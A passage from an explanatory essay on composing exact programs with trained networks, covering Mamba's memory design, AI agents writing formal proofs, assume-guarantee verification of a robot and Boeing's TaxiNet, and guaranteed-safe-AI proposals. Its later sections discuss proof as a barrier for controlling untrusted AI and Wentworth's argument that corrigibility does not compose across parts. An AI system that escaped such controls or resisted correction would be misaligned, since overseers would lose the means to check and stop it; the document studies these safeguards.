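| S4 (2021) | Derived, then trained | Nothing about the accuracy of the recovered history |
| Mamba (2023) | Simplified starting values, then trained | Old contents fade and can't grow by themselves |
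| Mamba-2 (2024) | One trained number per head | The same as for Mamba |

Mamba, by Gu and Tri Dao, keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. The usual starting values, −1, −2, −3 and so on, are the diagonal of a HiPPO matrix. The network also computes from each token how much to store and how quickly the memory fades, so the memory no longer follows one fixed equation. Mamba-2 reduces the matrix to a single number for each head, which removes what remained of the Legendre structure. Language models such as IBM's Granite 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combine Mamba-2 layers with attention layers.

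The last guarantee in the table survives training because the design enforces it. Mamba's software calculates each entry of A as minus the exponential of a trained number, so the entry is negative whatever value training produces. A designer can therefore keep a guarantee through training by building it into the form of the weights, as with Mohsenvand's attention layers for family relations.

The derivation was still useful after it no longer provided a guarantee. Gu and colleagues report that starting from the HiPPO matrix instead of a random one raised accuracy on pixel-by-pixel digit recognition from 60% to 98%. But Gu and Dao expected many other starting values to work for Mamba too, especially with large amounts of data. Their expectation fits Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge matters less as learning scales up.

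Dropping the derived values may not have been necessary. In 2021 Eliasmith and colleagues trained language models with LMU layers and found that they matched transformers while training on a tenth as much text, over a thousandfold range of scale. The models were small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed, derived memory would also work in a frontier model.

### Can AI agents do the work?

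If the main problem with composition is the labour of writing everything down, AI agents may remove it. The best evidence comes from formal mathematics, where every step of a proof must be explicit enough for a computer to check. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in 11 days by dozens of agents directed by one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

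People have taken far longer to do such work. Georges Gonthier and colleagues spent six years on a computer-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, and finished in 2012. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem had five years of funding from 2024. If agents can reduce years of detailed work to weeks, writing thousands of rules or compiling thousands of small programs no longer looks impractical.

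However, these tasks came with exact specifications. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n above 2. A proof checker can tell the agents at every step whether their work is valid, and people only need to make sure that the statement and the definitions it depends on are right. The agents also had human proofs to follow. Faisal reports a similar condition in the ARC Prize team's own account of the year, which credits frontier AI with working exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

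Goworek and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, which has exact rules, but not those of a good digit classifier. Both attempts took negligible human labour, so the difference was that no one knew how to write down a good method for recognising digits.

Agents can sometimes discover the rules themselves. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test, consists of small games with no instructions, and a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. In the standard set-up, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, it scored 62.7% at a total cost of about $26,000. When the software also preserved the model's internal reasoning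 between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Joffe and Eliasmith say their solver's main limitation is that it can't invent new operations or definitions of an object while working on a task, and GPT-6 Astra appears to do something close to that.

This is possible in the games because a player can test a guess by making a move and seeing what happens. A rule that has predicted every move so far may still be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up, so the model's rules are hypotheses, not specifications. To verify them, someone would have to compare them with the game's code, which contains the exact rules. A street or a hospital ward has no such code, and some experiments there would be too dangerous to try.

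Agents therefore greatly reduce the labour of composing systems for arithmetic, games with known rules and other tasks that people can specify exactly. To test directly whether labour was the main obstacle elsewhere, researchers could have agents extend the VSA solver's operations and object definitions using only the ARC-AGI training tasks, then measure its accuracy on tasks the agents had never seen. If the score rose from 3% to near the 50% that small trained networks reach, the shortage of hand-written knowledge would explain most of the gap. If the score hardly rose as the agents kept adding operations, the solver's design would be the problem.

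## Can a verified part give assurance about a larger system?

If people and AI agents can compose exact programs, but only training produces good perception, engineers will want systems with both. In such a system, a proof about the program gives some assurance about the whole only if someone can state what the program needs from the trained part.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to organise such a proof. Each part gets a contract, which promises that the part's outputs will meet a guarantee if its inputs meet an assumption. Engineers prove the contracts one at a time, then check that each assumption follows from the guarantees of the parts that supply the inputs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains part M and satisfies assumption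 A also has property P. Their rule for two parts is:

from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

If M₁ keeps the system safe whenever A holds, and M₂ always makes A hold, then M₁ and M₂ running together are safe.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall. When the robot is d metres away, a trained network N takes the camera image as input and outputs an estimate e of d. A hand-written controller then moves the robot forward by (e − 1)/2 metres, or leaves it where it is if e is below 1. The specification is that the robot never reaches the wall.

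A move reaches the wall only if (e − 1)/2 ≥ d, that is, if e ≥ 2d + 1. The controller's contract is therefore that d stays above 0 as long as e < 2d + 1 at every step. The proof is by induction, because a move shorter than the remaining distance always leaves some distance. No weaker assumption would work, since any estimate of 2d + 1 or more causes a collision. The network can be badly wrong from far away (at 10 metres it may output 20), but at 20 centimetres it has to output less than 1.4.

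To finish the proof, someone has to show that the network meets this assumption:

∀d > 0, ∀I ∈ Cam(d): N(I) < 2d + 1

Cam(d) is the set of all images that the camera could produce at distance d, in any light, with any dirt on the lens and anything painted on the wall. Nobody can write this set down, so a verifier can't check the network against it. Proofs of robustness cover only images close to particular photographs. Measured accuracy isn't enough either, because small error rates add up over a long run of images, as they do over many reads of a VSA memory.

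### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

An experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along taxiways has the same layout. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in a flight simulator, identified distinct kinds of failure and eliminated several by retraining the network. Tests like these can't show that no failures remain.

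Păsăreanu and colleagues instead calculated what the network would have to guarantee. They divided the plane's position into left, centre and right, and its heading into left, straight and right, and modelled the controller and the plane's motion as machines with finitely many states. They first used software to confirm that the plane stays safe if every estimate is correct. They then allowed the network to output any estimate, and used the software to work backwards from the unsafe states to the estimates that lead to them.

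For example, suppose the plane is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right. It has to turn left at once or it will break a safety limit. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- right of centre, pointing right
- right of centre, pointing straight
- at the centre, pointing right

The network's contract in this state is to output one of the three. Two of them are wrong but harmless, so the network can meet the contract without being accurate.

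Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove even this about TaxiNet, because the proof would also have to cover the camera and the weather. They instead turn the assumption into a monitor that checks the network's estimates while the plane is moving and aborts at the first one the assumption forbids. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, which the network is there to estimate.

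The monitor still guarantees safety in the model, because the model plane moves predictably. From a known starting point, the estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the path. The monitor has seven states with three positions and 301 with 101 positions. In each case, this is exactly the number of safe combinations of position and heading that the model plane can reach, so the monitor in effect tracks the plane through its past moves. The guarantee therefore requires no facts about TaxiNet, but it does require an exact model of the plane's motion, so a gust of wind or a worn tyre could invalidate it.

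The monitor would also stop the plane often. The researchers measured how often the network gives each estimate on 11,108 images. Based on those frequencies, a plane that starts centred and straight has a 29% chance of turning right unnecessarily. If it does, the network has a 26% chance of giving a forbidden estimate at the next step. Including the smaller risk on the left, the chance that the monitor would abort at the second step is about 8%. Over long runs, the chance of an abort approaches 100%.

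### From guarantees to probabilities

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a second study by the same group, calculates how likely the plane is to fail instead of trying to rule failure out. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of measured probabilities. For example, when the plane is pointing straight, the network's estimate is "straight" 67.5% of the time, "left" 30.4% and "right" 2.1%. A probabilistic model checker combines the table with models of the controller and the plane to calculate the chance of an error within a given number of steps. The table doesn't grow with the network, so the method works for networks of any size.

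The researchers also added a guard that checks the network's neurons for patterns that had accompanied bad estimates. About 82% of images pass it, and the network gets the heading right on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images.

The result depends on the accuracy of the table, and the calculation assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change. It also treats successive errors as independent, although successive images are usually taken in the same light.

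Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet gets the heading right on 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They therefore built a separate table for each lighting condition and calculated the worst-case chance that the plane strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps, assuming it has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

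| Light in the two stretches | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table makes the system look ten times worse than it is in good light and much better than it is in the dark.

To chain the stretches, Watson and colleagues add the chance of failing in the first to the chance of surviving it and failing in the second:

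b₁ + A₁b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ list the chance of an error in each stretch from every safe starting state, and A₁ holds the chances of moving from each safe state to each other one during the first stretch. If nobody knows the order of the stretches, the engineer needs a condition on the plane's likely position that every stretch preserves. Suppose that whenever the condition holds at the start of a stretch, the chance of an error is at most ε, and the condition holds again at the end if there was no error. Then k stretches in any order fail with a probability of at most

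1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This is assume-guarantee reasoning with probabilities. It is sound, given the tables, but the bound soon becomes useless. With an ε of 3%, the bound reaches 46% after 20 stretches.

### An exact rule inside a language model

The controller in these examples comes after the trained network. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025) instead puts an exact rule in the middle of one. It attaches a VSA module to Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model from 2024. The combined system answers the question "What is 842 mod 910?" (the remainder when 842 is divided by 910) as follows.

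1. **Encode.** The language model processes the question as usual until it reaches layer 17. A trained linear map then converts the hidden state at the last token into a VSA vector, which should be

   N1 ⊛ (HUNDREDS ⊛ EIGHT + TENS ⊛ FOUR + ONES ⊛ TWO) + N2 ⊛ (HUNDREDS ⊛ NINE + TENS ⊛ ONE + ONES ⊛ ZERO) + TYPE ⊛ MODULO

2. **Look up.** The module unbinds TYPE and compares the result with the vectors for the tasks it knows. If the best similarity is below 0.8, the module does nothing and the language model carries on alone. Otherwise the module unbinds the six digits.
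3. **Calculate.** An ordinary Python function computes the answer, 842.
4. **Return.** The module writes the answer as a VSA vector. A second trained map turns this vector into a hidden state, and the module averages it with the original one. The remaining layers then produce the output.

Only the calculation is exact. Looking up a symbol introduces a small error, as it does in any VSA memory. The two maps and all the language model's own layers were learned in training.

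*Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (Dhanraj, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, reports results from single runs on questions about numbers of up to three digits. The last column shows results for a model fine-tuned on the same questions with an equal number of extra weights.

| Task | With module | Unmodified | Told to reason step by step | Fine-tuned |
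|---|---|---|---|---|
| x mod y | 98.7% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 51.5% |
| x × y, last three digits | 95.6% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2% | 62.6% | 93.2% | 74.5% |
| Least common multiple, last three digits | 87.3% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| x² mod y | 58.9% | 7.0% | 32.7% | 5.5% |
| Bitwise AND | 91.2% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Bitwise XOR | 99.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Bitwise OR | 97.6% | 4.4% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
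| Addition (not in training) | 98.2% | 100% | 78.8% | 46.5% |
| Whole-number division (not in training) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 72.0% |

Dhanraj reports that the model with the module solved 15.4 times more problems than the alternatives (24.5 times in the earlier paper). Both figures overstate the typical gain because they average the ratios for separate tasks, and on multiplication the module beats the unmodified model by a factor of 87. Over the eight trained tasks, average accuracy was 90% with the module, 18% without it, 31% with step-by-step reasoning and 21% after fine-tuning. This is still a large improvement, but the model is small and now two years old.

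The Python function is correct for every pair of numbers, yet the system got 41% of the x² mod y questions wrong. The encoder misread the ones digit in 0.49% of cases, the tens digit in 1.2% and the hundreds digit in 0.57%, and a correct rule applied to a wrong digit usually gives a wrong answer. Dhanraj also suspects that a change at a single layer can't always make the remaining layers produce the right output. The thesis doesn't separate the effects of the two causes.

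A complete proof is feasible for this system, but only for one fixed wording of the questions. With a million pairs of numbers and eight trained tasks, eight million runs would cover every question. When Dhanraj varied the wording and cut the training set to 1,000 questions, the same design averaged 54% over all ten tasks. A larger encoder, which reads every token of the question instead of only the last, brought the average back up to 93%.

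### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for guaranteed safe AI would extend such contracts to everything an AI system affects. It combines the world model, safety specification and verifier described earlier. The verifier has to prove that the system's outputs lead to acceptable outcomes in the world model, but nobody has to understand the network that produces those outputs.

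Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component from weak to strong. A weak world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. A stronger one has been audited by human experts, and the strongest are provably consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect a complete model of the world. Where nobody knows a quantity or its probability, the model should allow for a range of possibilities. If events stop matching the model, a simple backup controller should take over.

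Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, had made a bolder case in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that even a far more intelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible, so proof is the one barrier that doesn't weaken as AI improves. Checking a proof takes very little intelligence, even though finding it may take a great deal, so people could let an AI they don't trust write both a program and its proof. They also hope that researchers will extract what trained networks have learned and turn it into ordinary code, and that computer chips will run only programs that come with a proof.

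Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the proposal, has since worked on something close to a small-scale version of it. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) study a car that has to brake for an obstacle. One trained network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another decides how hard to brake. To avoid listing every possible image, they replace the camera with a third network, which generates an image for any given distance. This network also takes a few inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so a range for each input defines a set of images. A verifier can then analyze all three networks and the car's motion together.

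Akinwande and colleagues divided the car's possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. On a greyscale version of the problem, the verifier proved that the car stops in time from everywhere in 6,536 cells and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The complete result took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, even though the model describes the car with only two numbers. It also relies on an older image generator, whose pictures score only 0.449 for similarity to the simulator's frames, where 1 is a perfect match. Their own generator, which produces colour images, scores 0.823. With it, the verifier had decided 82% of cells and hadn't yet tried most of the rest. The 82% figure is for a simpler distance estimator than the original, which uses attention and is much slower to verify.

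Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the image generator, and that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera. They trained and tested the generator on simulated images, so how closely it matches a real camera is unknown.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) centre on this missing connection. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so it can give a strong guarantee about a program but only an approximate one about the physical world. The harms that worry people most are the hardest to model. To prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything dangerous, someone would need a model that predicts what any DNA sequence would do in a human body. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the present state of the world,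 and nobody can collect those for a body or a city.

One reply is that a crude model is enough for a proof if it errs on the side of caution. The robot's controller works with any network whose estimates stay below 2d + 1, and its proof doesn't involve optics. Engineers can also change the world to fit a simple model, by fencing off a factory robot or, as with the hospital pump mentioned earlier, by capping the flow with a valve. Dickson's argument is weaker against specifications like these. It remains strong against the proposal's larger ambitions, because nobody knows a crude but cautious model of biology or politics that would still let an AI system do anything useful there.

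Recent results support each side on a different point. Verifiers have improved, and AI agents now write formal proofs that would have taken people years, which weakens the objection that proofs take too much labour. But faster proving doesn't make the model accurate. In all these studies of aircraft and cars, the step from the model to the real camera still depends on test images.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

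John Wentworth raised a different problem in 2022, in *Interpretability/Tool-ness/Alignment/Corrigibility are not Composable*. (A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down.) Wentworth argues that a system may lack one of these properties even if every part has it. For example, a network of a billion neurons may be unintelligible even though each neuron is easy to understand.

Connecting parts can create behaviour that no part has alone. Suppose one device doubles its input and another passes its input on unchanged. Each device's output stays within limits if its input does. But when the two feed each other in a loop, the signal doubles on every cycle and grows without limit.

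Assume-guarantee reasoning doesn't contradict this, because it requires a proof that the particular contracts fit together. If an engineer tried to chain the two devices, the proof would fail, as it should, because the limits on the doubler's output are always wider than the limits its input needs. The method works for properties that people can state at the connection between two parts, such as "the estimate is below 2d + 1". Nobody has found a contract of this kind for corrigibility, or for being aligned with what people want. A developer who builds an AI system from many models that each behaved well when tested separately therefore has no proof that the whole system will behave well.

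### Checking the answer

For some tasks, people can check each of a network's answers instead of proving anything about the network itself. In proof checkers such as Lean, for example, a small program applies the same fixed rules to every step of a proof, whether a mathematician, a language model or a random process wrote it.

The same approach works for some of Dhanraj's arithmetic tasks. Suppose a language model outputs 2 as the greatest common divisor of 842 and 910, along with the numbers 161 and −174. A checker confirms that 2 divides both 842 and 910, and that

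161 × 910 − 174 × 842 = 2

Any number that divides both 842 and 910 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 2 and can't be larger than 2. Two divisions and two multiplications are enough to prove the answer correct, however the language model produced it. The two extra numbers are a certificate, meaning evidence that makes an answer easy to check.

This works when people can state exactly what counts as a right answer and right answers have certificates short enough to check. The factors of a large number, a completed Sudoku and a timetable without clashes are their own certificates. A program can come with a proof that it meets its specification. For other questions, one answer is much easier to certify than its opposite. A solution to a 3-SAT puzzle can be checked quickly, but nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that could show, for every unsolvable puzzle, that it has no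 solution.

A checker with a loose specification accepts wrong answers. If a checker for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, it will accept an empty list for any input. It must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

A network can't provide a certificate for what it perceives. It can't prove from the image alone that a wall is 4 metres away, so a checker needs a second source of information, such as a laser rangefinder or TaxiNet's record of its own commands. Medical treatments and economic policies have no certificates either, because whether the answer is right depends on what happens next. People need a world model to check such a plan in advance, and Dickson's objections apply again.

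Checking also doesn't guarantee that a good answer will be available. A mathematician whose checker rejects a proof can wait for another, but a car approaching an obstacle has to act immediately. Its designers therefore need a fallback that they have proved safe from wherever the car is. Braking hard isn't safe if the car is already too close to stop.
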